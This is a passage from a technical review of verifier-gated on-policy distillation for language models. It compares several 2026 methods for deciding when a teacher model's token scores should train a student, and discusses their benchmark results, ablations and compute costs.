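| All three domains, 4B | 53.40 | 54.97 | 54.54 |
| All three domains, 35B | 60.99 | 61.78 | 61.94 |

In mathematics, withholding the teacher added 1.32 points at 4B and 0.07 at 35B. So about half of the smaller student's gain came from the gate, and nearly all of the larger student's gain came from the added reinforcement learning. The gate looks better in the multi-domain runs, where it alone added 1.57 points at 4B and 0.79 at 35B. Adding GRPO then lowered the 4B score by 0.43 points and raised the 35B score by 0.16.

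Even the mask-only gain has more than one possible explanation. Problems the teacher gets wrong tend to be hard, and dropping hard problems might help regardless of how good the teacher's scores are. A gate that closed equally often on random problems, or on problems of matched difficulty, would help settle this, but neither ablation includes one.

On rejected mathematics problems, 79.0% of the 4B student's groups and 84.7% of the 35B student's contained both passing and failing rollouts, so GRPO usually had a signal to learn from. The students were therefore often already producing correct answers, which a mistaken teacher could have made less likely.

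*Who Teaches Which Token?* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) tests a related gate more cleanly. The students answer science questions that come with a list of criteria for a good answer, and four expert teachers specialize in different kinds of criteria. When a student's rollout fails a criterion, the matching expert may teach the student only if the expert's own answer to the question satisfies that criterion. The expert's signal then applies only to the tokens to which the expert assigns the lowest probability and their immediate neighbors.

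This method runs GRPO on every problem, so the student receives reinforcement learning with or without the gate. Removing the gate lowered the 4B student's accuracy by 4.4 points on scientific reasoning, 1.6 on specialist chemistry and medicine, and 0.5 on general reasoning. Without the gate, the scientific-reasoning score was 50.6, below the 53.0 that GRPO reached with no teacher. This is better evidence than the TGOPD ablation that unchecked teaching can harm the student, although it too seems to rest on single training runs. Choosing which tokens receive the teacher's signal mattered even more than the gate. Applying the signal to the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered accuracy by 6.3, 12.1 and 5.6 points in the same three areas.

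### How strict the gate should be

*Verify Before You Distill* also varies the threshold, using five probes per problem and the 4B student in mathematics. Scores on all three benchmarks peaked when the gate required three passes out of five. They beat ungated distillation by 3.3 points on AIME 2025, 1.9 on AIME 2026 and 3.7 on HMMT. Looser gates helped less on AIME 2025 and HMMT. Requiring all five passes lowered the HMMT score to 52.0, below the ungated score of 54.3.

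The probabilities above would predict a peak in the middle. A gate that needs one pass in five admits a teacher with a success rate of 0.3 more than four times out of five, while a gate that needs all five rejects a teacher with a success rate of 0.9 about 41% of the time. But a stricter gate also sends more problems to GRPO, so the sweep doesn't isolate the quality of the teacher's signal. With one short run per setting, the sweep supports a rough majority rule but not a much more precise threshold.

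### What the probes cost

The teacher typically runs on its own machines, which are idle most of the time while the student generates its answers. In the 4B mathematics runs, probing raised average utilization of the teacher's processors from 9.8% without a gate to 78.9%. Most of the probing used this idle time, so the average training step took only 5.9% longer in a matched comparison on code at 35B.

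That figure depends on having idle machines. The teacher is as large as the student and writes three probes for every four student rollouts, so the two models together generate roughly 75% more text if their responses are similar in length. A developer who rents the teacher by the token would pay for the extra text. Xu and Zhang need only one probe per expert for each question and reuse it for every rollout, but their median step still took 147 seconds, compared with 95 for GRPO alone. Part of that difference comes from scoring the student's text, which any form of distillation requires.

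### Four premises behind the gate

For a gate of this kind to help in the way its designers intend, four things have to be true:

1. Teachers fail on particular problems, and a few samples are enough to identify them.
2. When a teacher supervises a problem it gets wrong, its errors reach the student.
3. The verifier can detect those errors.
4. A teacher that answers a problem correctly also scores the student's text on that problem well.

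The gate assumes that the teacher's failures fall on identifiable problems. This premise looks solid because success rates vary widely between problems. Ma's teacher solved 21% of problems on all four attempts, whereas a uniform success rate of 38%, its average in the main experiment, would have produced only about 2%. If the rate were uniform, the probes would pick out lucky samples and the gate would close at random. The verifier also identifies unreliable problems better than the teacher's confidence does, which barely separated them from reliable ones on code.

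The evidence that a teacher's errors reach the student is mixed. The mask-only gains are what one would expect if they do, and so is Xu and Zhang's result that ungated teaching performed worse than plain GRPO. Li and colleagues showed transmission directly in their planted-error experiments, mainly to students that already made the mistake occasionally.

Xu and Zhang also describe a case in which a specific error seems to pass from teacher to student. Asked why a helium balloon in an accelerating car tilts forward, the expert explained the pressure difference correctly but concluded that the net force on the balloon points backward, and it failed two of the six criteria. A student trained on that expert's scores for every token failed the same two, while the gated student passed all six. However, Xu and Zhang chose the case because the disagreement was so clear. The starting model had also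 already failed those two criteria in the rollout they show, so the expert may have left an existing error uncorrected rather than taught a new one.

Matching errors are weak evidence that a student learned its mistakes from the teacher. In *EchoDistill* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about audio, the student gave the teacher's wrong answer in 34% of the cases where the teacher was wrong. Yet a gate had excluded from the reward about 98% of the teacher signals that a verifier had marked as wrong, so many of the shared mistakes probably came from somewhere else.

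Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, report results that are harder to reconcile with this premise. They called a rollout noisy if the teacher penalized the tokens of a correct final answer or rewarded those of a wrong one. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher, 30.6% of rollouts were noisy. Training only on noisy rollouts, only on the others, or on all of them gave similar accuracy on AIME 2024. So did replacing the teacher with a fixed advantage of −0.5 on the 20% of tokens the student found least likely. If much of the benefit of distillation comes from pruning unlikely tokens, a teacher's mistakes may matter less than the case for gating assumes.

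I would not take this as a refutation.

The answer tokens are a tiny part of a rollout and mostly follow from the reasoning before them, so a noisy rollout can still have sound scores on its other tokens. The comparison also used only four samples per problem on a small test set, which could hide a difference of a few points. And it sorted rollouts by the sign of the answer's score, whereas TGOPD sorts problems by whether the teacher can solve them.

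The TGOPD experiments rely on the verifier detecting the teacher's errors more than they test whether it does. They use domains with automatic checks, such as matching answers or running code, and the same verifier determines both the gate's verdict and the GRPO reward. Passing the gate can mean little when answers are easy to guess. By the gate's formula, a teacher that guesses at random would open the two-of-three gate half of the time on true-or-false questions, and about 10% of the time on questions with five options.

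The premise that a teacher who answers well also scores well has the least support, because the probes test whether the teacher can solve a problem from the beginning, while distillation uses its judgment partway through a student's attempt. Wang and colleagues' most accurate teacher was a poor judge of its student's rollouts. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher's ability to finish a student's partial solution differs clearly between rollouts that end correctly and those that don't. TGOPD's gains suggest only that the teacher's scores are more useful on accepted problems than on rejected ones, which is a weaker claim than the premise. Its teachers started as copies of the student, so the student's text was probably more familiar to them than it would be to an unrelated model.

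A teacher's scores can still be useful on problems it answers wrongly. In *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a teacher answer each problem once, then varied the weight given to its scores on the problems it failed. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 55.0% with full weight, 55.5% with zero weight and 56.4% with a reduced weight. It reached 57.1% when the weight depended on how training on the teacher's successful problems had changed the probability of each rollout. These gaps are small, and judging by a single answer will mark as failed many problems that the teacher usually solves. Still, the results suggest that a gate loses some useful guidance if it discards all the teacher's scores on failed problems.

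A gate can also test the teacher's token probabilities directly. *The Next Screenshot Knows* (2026) trains a model to operate a phone, using a privileged teacher that is given the screen that followed the correct action. At each position in the student's response, the method takes the token the teacher finds most likely. It joins these tokens into an action and lets the teacher supervise only if that action matches the demonstrated one. The check therefore covers the same probabilities that the student will train on. It suits a response that is one short command, such as a tap at a given point. In a long proof, each of the teacher's preferred tokens would continue the student's text, not the teacher's previous choices, so the joined tokens would rarely form an argument that a verifier could check.

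## Gates that also use the student's result

TGOPD's gate tests only the teacher. If a developer instead checks one answer from each model, every problem falls into one of four cases: both right, only the teacher right, only the student right, or both wrong. Two methods from 2026 use a separate training rule for each case, and their rules differ most when only the student is right.

### How often each case occurs

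*FORKLEFT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distilled a 30-billion-parameter teacher into a 4-billion-parameter diffusion language model, which fills in masked positions in a flexible order instead of writing from left to right. *DuoOPD* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary language models. Its main experiments include a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 0.6-billion-parameter student, trained on four-option science questions. The first two columns below compare *FORKLEFT*'s teacher with its untrained student on two mathematics test sets, and the last covers rollouts from *DuoOPD*'s training runs.

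| | GSM8K | MATH500 | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 74.8% | 57.6% | 56.9% |
| Only the teacher right | 15.6% | 22.2% | 21.5% |
| Only the student right | 8.0% | 15.0% | 6.9% |
| Both wrong | 1.7% | 5.2% | 14.7% |

On the science questions, the student was right 73% of the time when the teacher was right and 32% of the time when the teacher was wrong. This is the usual pattern, because hard questions tend to be hard for both models. On the mathematics sets, unusually, the student did about equally well whether the teacher was right or wrong (83% and 83% on GSM8K, 72% and 74% on MATH500). Many of the teacher's failures there may have been slips or badly formatted answers that had little to do with difficulty. If so, one wrong answer is weak evidence that the teacher cannot solve the problem.

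### What to do in each case

| | ForkLeft | DuoOPD |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | Reinforce the student's tokens | Reinforce the student's tokens, more where the teacher favors them |
| Only the teacher right | Match the teacher's probabilities | Penalize the student's tokens, using a teacher that has its own correct answer in the prompt |
| Both wrong | Imitate a reference solution, if there is one | Penalize the student's tokens, more where the teacher disfavors them |
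| Only the student right | Drop the problem | Reinforce all the student's tokens equally |

When both models are right, the student already has a working solution, so there is little reason to pull it toward the teacher's wording, but plain distillation would do so anyway. In Yu and colleagues' smaller pair, the teacher's average token score on these rollouts was −1.31.

DuoOPD prevents this by letting the student's result fix the sign of every token's advantage. If $d$ is the usual distillation advantage, the new one is

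$$A = \begin{cases} \log(1+e^{d}) & \text{if the student is right} \\ -\log(1+e^{-d}) & \text{if the student is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The first line is always positive and the second always negative. In the earlier example of one decisive token, the teacher gave the right token an advantage of −2.3 and the wrong one +1.1. Under this rule, the right token gets +0.10 in a successful rollout, and the wrong token gets −0.29 in a failed one. Both signs are now correct, though the right token's advantage is very small. The rule also needs only one rollout per problem, so it has no equivalent of GRPO's unanimous groups.

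The teacher can help most when it is right and the student is wrong. In this case, ForkLeft uses forward KL to compare the two models' full distributions at positions sampled from the student's failed rollout, so the student learns which tokens the teacher would prefer. DuoOPD only lowers the probability of what the student wrote, including any sound steps. Because teachers agree with most of the tokens in failed rollouts, DuoOPD tries to make the teacher score more strictly by putting the teacher's own correct answer in its prompt before it scores the student's text. The average score on these rollouts was −1.80 in runs with the answer and −1.35 in runs without it.

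When the teacher and student are both wrong, ForkLeft trains the student to imitate a reference solution, which is ordinary supervised learning. DuoOPD needs no reference solution, but its penalties don't identify a better answer.

### When only the student is right

Liu and colleagues drop problems that the student solves and the teacher gets wrong, because imitating the teacher on them could make the student unlearn a correct answer. Dropping them is safe, but it discards verified successes that are the student's best chance to become better than its teacher.

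Yu and colleagues reinforce every token in the rollout with the same positive weight, which is the average of the weights that the formula above would have given to such rollouts from the same subject in that batch. This keeps the total reinforcement about the same, but its distribution no longer depends on the failing teacher. The teacher often disagrees with the student on the answer itself. In one of their examples, the student correctly chose option A and the teacher chose B. The student's token "A" would have received +0.00019 with teacher-dependent weights, but received +0.524 with the shared weight.

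The same example also shows the risk, because the student had explained the methods' abbreviated names incorrectly and those tokens received +0.524 too. On four-option questions, many right answers may be lucky guesses. The untrained student scored 36.5%, and if it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, about 58% of its right answers were guesses. By the end of training, when it scored 67%, that share would have fallen to about 16%.

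Neither study settles whether to reinforce these rollouts or drop them, because Yu and colleagues did not try dropping them and Liu and colleagues did not try reinforcing them. Yu and colleagues did test two alternatives to the shared weight. Average accuracy fell by 0.76 points when they replaced it with the plain distillation advantage, and by 0.71 when they kept the weights positive but let the teacher set their sizes. Reinforcement seems the better choice for problems with answers that are hard to guess, where a correct result is good evidence of sound reasoning. The case for it is weaker on multiple-choice questions, although Yu and colleagues' gains came on questions of that kind.

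### Which cases produce the gains

DuoOPD raised average accuracy from 64.39% with plain distillation to 66.97% in the smaller pair, and from 67.28% to 73.26% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. Each figure averages three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.3 points between runs, so both gains are probably real. The Llama student slightly exceeded its teacher's 72.73%, and 2.12 points of its 5.98-point gain came from questions the teacher had failed. The method's main extra computation is generating one teacher answer per problem in advance, which took 23% to 30% as much processor time as a training run, though later runs can reuse the answers.

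Yu and colleagues then restored the plain distillation advantage in one case at a time, using the smaller pair. Accuracy fell by 1.53 points where only the teacher was right, 1.06 where both were wrong, 1.05 where both were right and 0.76 where only the student was right. These differences are too small to rank the cases with confidence. But the student-only case made up just 6.9% of rollouts, so each of those rollouts had a larger effect than average.

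Fixing the signs alone gave an accuracy of 64.56%, practically the same as plain distillation. This version applied the formula above in all four cases, but without the shared weight or the teacher's answer in the teacher's prompt. Removing only the teacher's answer lowered accuracy by 1.49 points.

ForkLeft improved its student on all ten benchmarks, by 4.9 points on average, but it also changes the order in which the student generates text and the context in which the models are compared. Liu and colleagues tested those changes but never tested the four-way rule separately. The closest evidence is an experiment on the roughly 30% of training questions that only the teacher solved. Distillation on those questions alone raised the average score by 3.2 points, so they probably account for much of the full method's improvement. Supervised training on correct answers to the same questions raised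 it by 4.5 points and did better than distillation on every benchmark, though often by a single problem. For these questions, having a correct answer to learn from may therefore matter more than the teacher's token scores.

### Gates that never test the teacher's answer

A cheaper gate needs no teacher answers at all. It adds up the teacher's advantages over the student's rollout and compares the sign of the total with the verifier's verdict. If $G$ is the total, the gate keeps the rollout when

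- the verifier accepts it and $G$ is positive, or
- the verifier rejects it and $G$ is negative.

Suppose the student's log-probabilities for its own tokens sum to −60 and the teacher's sum to −75, so $G$ is −15. If the final answer is wrong, the teacher's signal and the verifier's result both favor making the rollout less likely, so the gate keeps it and every token receives its usual distillation signal. If the final answer is right, the negative $G$ conflicts with the verifier's result, so the gate drops the rollout.

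Akhondzadeh and colleagues' method, RG-OPD, follows this rule. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with a 14-billion-parameter teacher and averaged the student's scores on six benchmarks at two limits on response length.

| | 1K tokens | 8K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 42.71 | 45.59 |
| Ungated distillation | 44.02 | 50.90 |
| RG-OPD | 46.94 | 53.74 |

The gate added 2.92 points at the shorter limit and 2.84 at the longer one. (The paper's text gives the second gap as 6.8 points, which is inconsistent with its own averages.) The gate did not prevent all the harm from distillation. On IFEval, the instruction-following test, the untrained student scored 52.1 at the shorter limit, the gated student 48.6 and the ungated one 46.3.

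RG-OPD uses the GRPO advantage to decide whether a rollout succeeded, and it treats an advantage of zero as failure. This is a flaw because every rollout has zero advantage when the whole group is correct. The gate then keeps the correct rollouts that the teacher disfavors and trains the student away from them.

Gan and colleagues' version, RA-OPD, avoids this by using the verifier's verdict directly. Its gain over ungated distillation was larger, and filtering added only about 0.1 hours to a 4.4-hour run.

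| Student and task | Ungated | RA-OPD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 40.68 | 45.88 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 44.34 | 49.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, mathematics | 64.43 | 69.34 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, code | 55.04 | 58.97 |

These gains are large and consistent, but the gate may not work for the reason its designers give. The teacher's total was negative on 94% of rollouts in one setting and 92% in the other. At least 88% of the rollouts the gate dropped must therefore have been correct, and at least three quarters of those it kept were failures. In practice, the rule comes close to training only on failed rollouts. Gan and colleagues write that the gate keeps nearly all correct rollouts early in training, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.

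This also suggests another source for the gains. A token's logit moves according to its advantage relative to the student's average at that position, so in ungated training a negative average cancels out and does not by itself make correct answers less likely. Once the gate removes most of the correct rollouts, the negative average no longer cancels out, and the remaining negative scores push the student away from its failures. The gate may therefore add a crude form of reinforcement learning from the verifier's verdicts, as well as removing bad guidance.

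Gan and colleagues' ablations fit this reading. They trained an 8-billion-parameter student only on the rollouts that the gate would drop. Training raised its score from 26.30 to 43.41, within a point of the score from ungated distillation. If the guidance on those rollouts were mostly harmful, the student should have scored much lower.

Dropping only correct rollouts with negative totals gave 45.31, and dropping only failed rollouts with positive totals gave 45.83. The full rule reached 49.43. Its gain of 5.1 points over ungated distillation is about twice the sum of the two separate gains. The ablation includes no measure of variation between runs, so this gain needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

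### Applying the verdict token by token

A gate can also compare the verdict with each token's score instead of the total. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* ignores any token whose advantage has the wrong sign for the student's result. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, this improved on plain distillation by 0.44 points in the smaller pair and 1.40 in the Llama pair, both within run-to-run variation. The gate left correct rollouts with an average weight of only 0.08 to 0.09, so the student learned little from them.

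*SG-OPD* (2026) amplifies the tokens on which the teacher and verifier agree. It adds a multiple of the gap between the teacher and the student's starting model, which pushes the student beyond the teacher's probabilities. Plain distillation averaged 27.55% accuracy on four competition sets. Amplifying every token at the method's strength lowered this to 24.71%, while amplifying only the agreeing tokens raised it to 28.78%. The full method, which also trains the student on verified teacher solutions early on, reached 29.53%.

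The best run kept the normal weight on tokens where the teacher's score conflicts with the final result. Reducing that weight by 30% lowered the gate-only result to 28.26%, and replacing the teacher's scores on these tokens with GRPO advantages lowered it to 27.06%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller gap could be noise. Still, *SG-OPD* offers no evidence that ignoring the teacher on these tokens helps the student. The teacher is probably right about the token in many of these conflicts, because a single verdict covers both the good and bad steps in an answer.

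### Choosing among several teachers

Developers who merge specialist models into one student usually send each problem to the teacher for its domain. *Verify Before You Distill* points out that this routing doesn't check whether the teacher can solve the particular problem. A mathematics specialist may fail a mathematics problem that the coding specialist solves.

*Learn from Whoever Is Right* (2026) selects teachers by checked answers instead of domain labels. Before training, every specialist teacher answers every question, and only those the verifier marks correct may help with that question. During training, the student writes a group of rollouts. A correct rollout serves as an example for the rest of the group, and each incorrect one goes to the eligible specialists for feedback. The feedback and the correct rollout go into the prompt of a privileged teacher, a slowly updated copy of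 the student, and the student trains on that copy's probabilities. Because the specialists never score the student's tokens, this reduces the problem of unfamiliar text. However, the verifier has checked only the specialists' answers, not their feedback or the copy that does the scoring.

Adding teachers makes it more likely that one of them can solve the problem, but also that one passes by luck. If four teachers guess at random on a four-option question, at least one is right 68% of the time.

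Under Xu and Zhang's gate, an expert teacher corrects the student only on the criteria for a good answer that the teacher meets and the student fails. The teacher can therefore correct a calculation even if its own answer got the reaction mechanism wrong. A rollout that fails two kinds of criteria can have two teachers, but each token gets at most one.

The results suggest that using the wrong expert is worse than using none. On scientific reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 53.0 with GRPO alone. It scored 50.1 with experts chosen by domain and 49.3 with experts chosen at random. The domain-based version also applied the teacher's signal to every token, so the choice of expert explains only part of its lower score.

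The expert's signal is always a penalty, which grows with disagreement in either direction. The penalty also applies to the neighbors of the targeted tokens, so it makes a neighbor less likely even when the expert strongly prefers it, which looks like a mistake in the method.

*Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher* (2026) makes the choice separately for each token. It gives several copies of the student different reference material and takes a majority vote on whether the token should become more or less likely. However, copies of one model can share a mistake, and no verifier checks individual tokens.

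A passing verdict therefore means different things in different gates. In a probe, it shows that the teacher can produce an acceptable answer to the problem from the beginning. In RG-OPD and RA-OPD, it shows only that the teacher's overall judgment of one rollout is in the right direction, so a teacher that could never solve the problem can pass. In Xu and Zhang's test, it shows that an expert's own answer meets one criterion that the student missed, even if the rest of that answer is wrong.

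## Whether a correct answer makes a reliable teacher

A teacher that passes its probes can still guide the student badly. The student's text may mislead the teacher, the teacher's prompt may have contained the solution, or the student may be unable to use the teacher's corrections.

### Taking over the student's attempt

*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* tested how accurately a teacher completes a student's partial answers. Qwen3 models answered problems from four mathematics datasets, and a verifier marked each answer correct or incorrect. The experimenters cut the answers off at several lengths and had a privileged teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy stayed level or rose with longer prefixes from correct answers, but fell markedly with longer prefixes from incorrect ones, even though the teacher had the solution.

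Researchers call this decline prefix failure. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, as a prefix whose errors make the correct solution unreachable without a retraction or a contradiction. A teacher that reads "7 × 8 = 54, and adding 6 gives" can continue consistently with 60 or stop to fix the mistake. If it assigns 60 a higher probability than the student does, training makes the wrong number more likely, even if the teacher would never have made the original mistake itself.

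The size of the effect varies widely between pairs of models. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation: Where Does the Teacher's Advantage Live?*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) selected ten problems that the teacher solved in all four attempts and the student in none. A gate would open on these problems. The teacher then continued 40 of the student's failed rollouts from thousands of points. It reached the right answer 94.4% of the time from points in the first fifth of a rollout, 90.8% from the fourth fifth and 74.8% from the last. This teacher could therefore recover from most of the student's errors until quite late.

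Other teachers do worse. In *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026), a Qwen3-4B teacher led its student by 48.50 points when both started from the problem, but by only 9.87 when the teacher continued from the first 90% of the student's rollouts. The student's accuracy is the same wherever its rollout is cut, because continuing its own prefix produces another ordinary sample. The teacher's lead therefore measures how much it can still improve on the student from that point. Some loss is unavoidable once most of an answer is written, but training the teacher further on student prefixes restored the lead to 35.19 points, so most of the loss came from the teacher's difficulty with the student's text.

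*How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) found a smaller gap. Its teacher scored 57.80% from the start of a problem and 53.66% on average from prefixes covering 20% to 80% of the student's rollouts. Reinforcement learning improved the teacher's independent solving more than its ability to continue from student prefixes. Training on those prefixes improved continuation, but the resulting teacher solved fewer problems alone. The adapted Qwen3-4B teacher in *Meet Students Where They Are* also lost accuracy on fresh problems, yet its student improved. A developer who chose between these teachers by testing them from the start of each problem would pick the wrong one.

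One remedy is to trust the teacher only near the beginning of an incorrect rollout. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* keeps the teacher's scores for every token of a correct rollout but only for the first 100 tokens of an incorrect one. It sets that limit where the teacher's average uncertainty on incorrect rollouts begins to exceed its average uncertainty on correct ones. The method beat ordinary self-distillation by 2.1 to 2.7 points across three model sizes. It also switches between forward and reverse KL depending on whether the rollout is correct, so the limit explains only part of the gain.

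A teacher's scores may not show that it could rescue a rollout. On the problems Ma's teacher always solved, tokens where it agreed with a failed rollout still made up 14.76% of all tokens.

### When the teacher has seen the solution

Suppose a problem asks how many positive integers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3, 19 multiples of 5, and 6 multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. A privileged teacher has "46" in its prompt but cannot work out the overlap. It writes that 33 + 19 = 52, subtracts 6 "to correct for the endpoints", and gives 46. The verifier accepts this answer and would accept every other probe from the same teacher, so the gate always opens.

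A test that every teacher passes can't show which teachers understand the problem. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a teacher understands a problem. If teachers that understand it pass 90% of the time and teachers that don't understand it pass 5% of the time, a single pass raises that chance to about 95%. If both kinds of teacher have the answer and always pass, the chance stays at 50%.

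The copied answer can then distort the scores. If a student doesn't subtract the overlap and gets 52, this teacher will still favor "46" as the final answer, so training rewards a number that the student's reasoning does not support. If another student correctly subtracts the six multiples of 15, the teacher may penalize the explanation because it doesn't match the one about endpoints.

TGOPD's probes avoid this problem because its teachers do not see the solution. In self-distillation, probing a privileged teacher without the solution does not fix the problem, because the teacher is then the student or an earlier copy of it. The probe would measure whether the student can answer the question.

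Real privileged teachers usually see a full worked solution, so they have less need to invent steps, but they sometimes copy the solution. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) gave teachers the solutions to hard problems that the model had failed in all 12 screening attempts. Accuracy rose substantially, while a solution to a different problem barely helped. In a blind audit of the confirmed improvements, 33.3% closely reproduced the supplied solution, and only 45.7% were self-contained derivations. Copying a sound solution is better than inventing one, but it is little evidence of whether the teacher can judge a student who took a different approach. Copying is probably less common on easier problems.

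A final answer alone seems to be poor teaching material. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, cites a comparison in which a strong teacher trained a weaker student. The student scored 59.5 on the exam benchmark C-Eval when the teacher had the final answer, and 63.0 when the teacher had no extra information. The review concludes that extra information helps by conveying a skill, whether or not the answer in it is correct. Teachers given wrong solutions can sometimes help.

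Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Own Solutions* that verifying a solution certifies only its end result. The solution may contain detours or mistakes that the model recovered from, and two verified solutions to the same problem may follow contradictory paths. The researchers prove that a student trained against teachers given different verified solutions is drawn toward an average of those teachers. For example, suppose two solutions have equal weight, and the teacher gives an algebraic opening a probability of 0.9 with one and 0.1 with the other. The best-fitting student then gives that opening a probability of 0.5.

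A student that learns that average can still pick either opening and stay with it. The harm would come later, when a teacher given the geometric solution scores an algebraic rollout and favors steps that don't fit. The experiments support the warning better than the proof does. Shan and colleagues tried five ways of adding this kind of distillation to GRPO, and all five did worse than GRPO alone. In their own method, the verifier sets the direction of each update and the teacher sets only its size.

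A teacher that has the correct solution can discourage the reconsidering that a student without it needs to do. In *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that a teacher with a verified solution penalized words such as "Wait" and "Maybe", which students write when they reconsider, and rewarded words that follow easily once the answer is known. With Qwen3-8B, GRPO averaged 57.4% on five mathematics benchmarks. Adding the teacher's signal cut this to 30.6%, while adding a signal with the opposite sign instead raised it to 65.7%.

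This result does not hold everywhere. In another comparison, the same student model scored 64.8% with self-distillation and 64.0% with GRPO. Before training, the model scored 25.5% on AIME 2024 in Shen and colleagues' study and 75.8% in the other, so the two studies must have run it in very different ways.

### Corrections the student cannot use

A teacher may be right about a token and still not help the student much. To measure this, Li, Hou and colleagues went back to the ten problems that the teacher always solved and the student never did in four attempts. They found 5,926 places in the 40 failed rollouts where the two models preferred different next tokens. At each place, the teacher wrote one or more tokens, then the student finished the rollout. For comparison, the student also continued 16 times from the same place without help.

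| Teacher writes | Gain in success over an unaided retry |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 1.41 points |
| 16 tokens | 3.25 points |
| 128 tokens | 16.51 points |
| The rest of the rollout | 79.68 points |

A single teacher token raised the success rate from 9.91% to 11.31%. The improvement is statistically clear but tiny compared with what the teacher achieved by finishing the solution itself. On these problems, most of the teacher's advantage came from what it would have written next, which the student could not produce.

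But distillation changes the student's choices at many places, so the effect of a single token understates what a teacher can offer. On 200 randomly chosen problems, Li, Hou and colleagues replaced the student's tokens with the teacher's at positions chosen by a selection rule and let the student write the rest. With about 408 replacements per rollout, the student's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 74.5%, close to the teacher's 76.9%. About 24 replacements where the two models disagreed most raised it to 54.3%, compared with 36.1% for a similar number at random positions.

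These replacements also provide some of the best evidence for checking the teacher's answer. The table groups the 200 problems by whether each model solved them at least once in four attempts, and shows the student's accuracy with and without frequent replacements.

| Who can solve the problem | Student alone | With teacher's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Only the teacher | 6.5% | 66.6% |
| Both | 50.5% | 90.5% |
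| Neither | 3.4% | 10.2% |
| Only the student | 31.2% | 18.8% |

The teacher's tokens helped a lot on problems the teacher could solve and very little on problems neither model could solve. The last row shows the kind of drop a gate should prevent, but it covers only 16 rollouts, and the drop is a difference of two. So across problems, a correct answer from the teacher does predict useful guidance, at least for this pair of models, but it predicts what the student will learn much less well.

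After training, the student had adopted the teacher's preference at only 35.5% of the places where they had originally disagreed. Single corrections produced a larger than average gain, 5.27 points, where the teacher's preferred token was outside the student's 16 most likely choices. Yet the student learned only 14.6% of those preferences, compared with 37.0% of the others. This is partly because the training loss covered only the student's top 16 tokens, so it did not directly raise the probability of any others. With students from the Llama and Gemma families, agreement with the teacher rose during training without a matching rise in accuracy.

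### Admitting a teacher by its effect on the student

A developer could measure directly how much a teacher helps the student, rather than using a correct answer as a proxy. In *RE-0*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this for agents that control simulated robots by writing code. When the student fails a task, a diagnostic model looks for the earliest piece of code that may have caused the failure, and the teacher rewrites only that piece. The simulator returns to its saved state just before the error and runs two versions, one with the teacher's replacement and one with a fresh attempt by the student. In both, the student writes all the code that follows.

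The comparison runs at least eight times, and up to 48 if the result is unclear, with the same random events in each pair. The student trains on the patch only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the improvement is above zero. This test covers all three problems because the teacher works from the student's own state, must change what happens next, and must leave the student able to continue.

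The test was demanding. When the student taught itself, it got no admissions in 34 cycles. Small expert models trained for particular tasks got none in 32 attempts, often because their patches broke the required format. A strong commercial model got 4 in 13. The test also caught a harmful patch from that model, which had cut the student's successes from 8 in 16 runs to 1 in 16.

Zhang and colleagues compared admission rules on a task in which two robot arms lift an object. The untrained student succeeded in 2 of 50 trials.

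| Training examples kept | Number | Average successes in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 25 | 3.7 |
| Measured effect above zero | 7 | 4.3 |
| Confidence interval above zero | 3 | 9.7 |
| Teacher programs that succeeded | 27 | 6.0 |

The last row is the closest equivalent of checking the teacher's answer. The strict test did better on average with a ninth of the examples, but the advantage is uncertain because its three training runs gave 11, 5 and 13 successes against 5, 9 and 4. On a block-stacking task, three local patches raised the student to 46 successes in 50, while eight complete, successful teacher demonstrations left it at 3. This is good evidence for correcting the student's own attempts, but not for using the confidence interval, because simply keeping the patches that led to success selected the same three.

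Training on a patch may not help the student, even if the patch measurably helped during the task. In a second round on the lifting task, only one patch passed, with a small measured benefit. Training on it together with earlier examples lowered the success rate from 76% to 58%, and a repeat with a different random seed lowered it to 46%. Zhang and colleagues had to test the finished student to discover the drop, and then went back to the previous version.

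Testing a patch's effect also takes much more computation than a probe. Testing 110 patches took 4,192 partial runs, or about 38 per patch and 221 for each of the 19 admitted. These figures exclude rejected candidates and the original failed attempts. TGOPD needs only three teacher answers per problem. Measurements of effect also go out of date as the student improves and stops making the old mistakes.

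Small corrections would take far more continuations to test. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 1.4-point gain from one token in Li, Hou and colleagues' experiment, a developer would need roughly 7,500 continuations with the teacher's token and 7,500 without it. Detecting an improvement from 30% to 60% would take only about 40 of each. This kind of test therefore suits large corrections, such as a block of code, but is impractical for filtering individual token scores.

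A compromise that takes less compute would have the teacher finish a few of the student's failed rollouts and check those answers. This would detect prefix failure with little more compute than ordinary probes need. It would not establish whether the student could use the guidance, as the gap between 1.41 and 79.68 points shows.

### Correcting the teacher with the student's successes

A developer can also use the verifier to improve the teacher. *VISTA* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps ordinary self-distillation but adds an update from student to teacher. When the verifier accepts a student's rollout, the teacher moves toward the student's probabilities at the 16 or so tokens where the two disagree most. Limiting the update to these tokens keeps the teacher from becoming a copy of the student.

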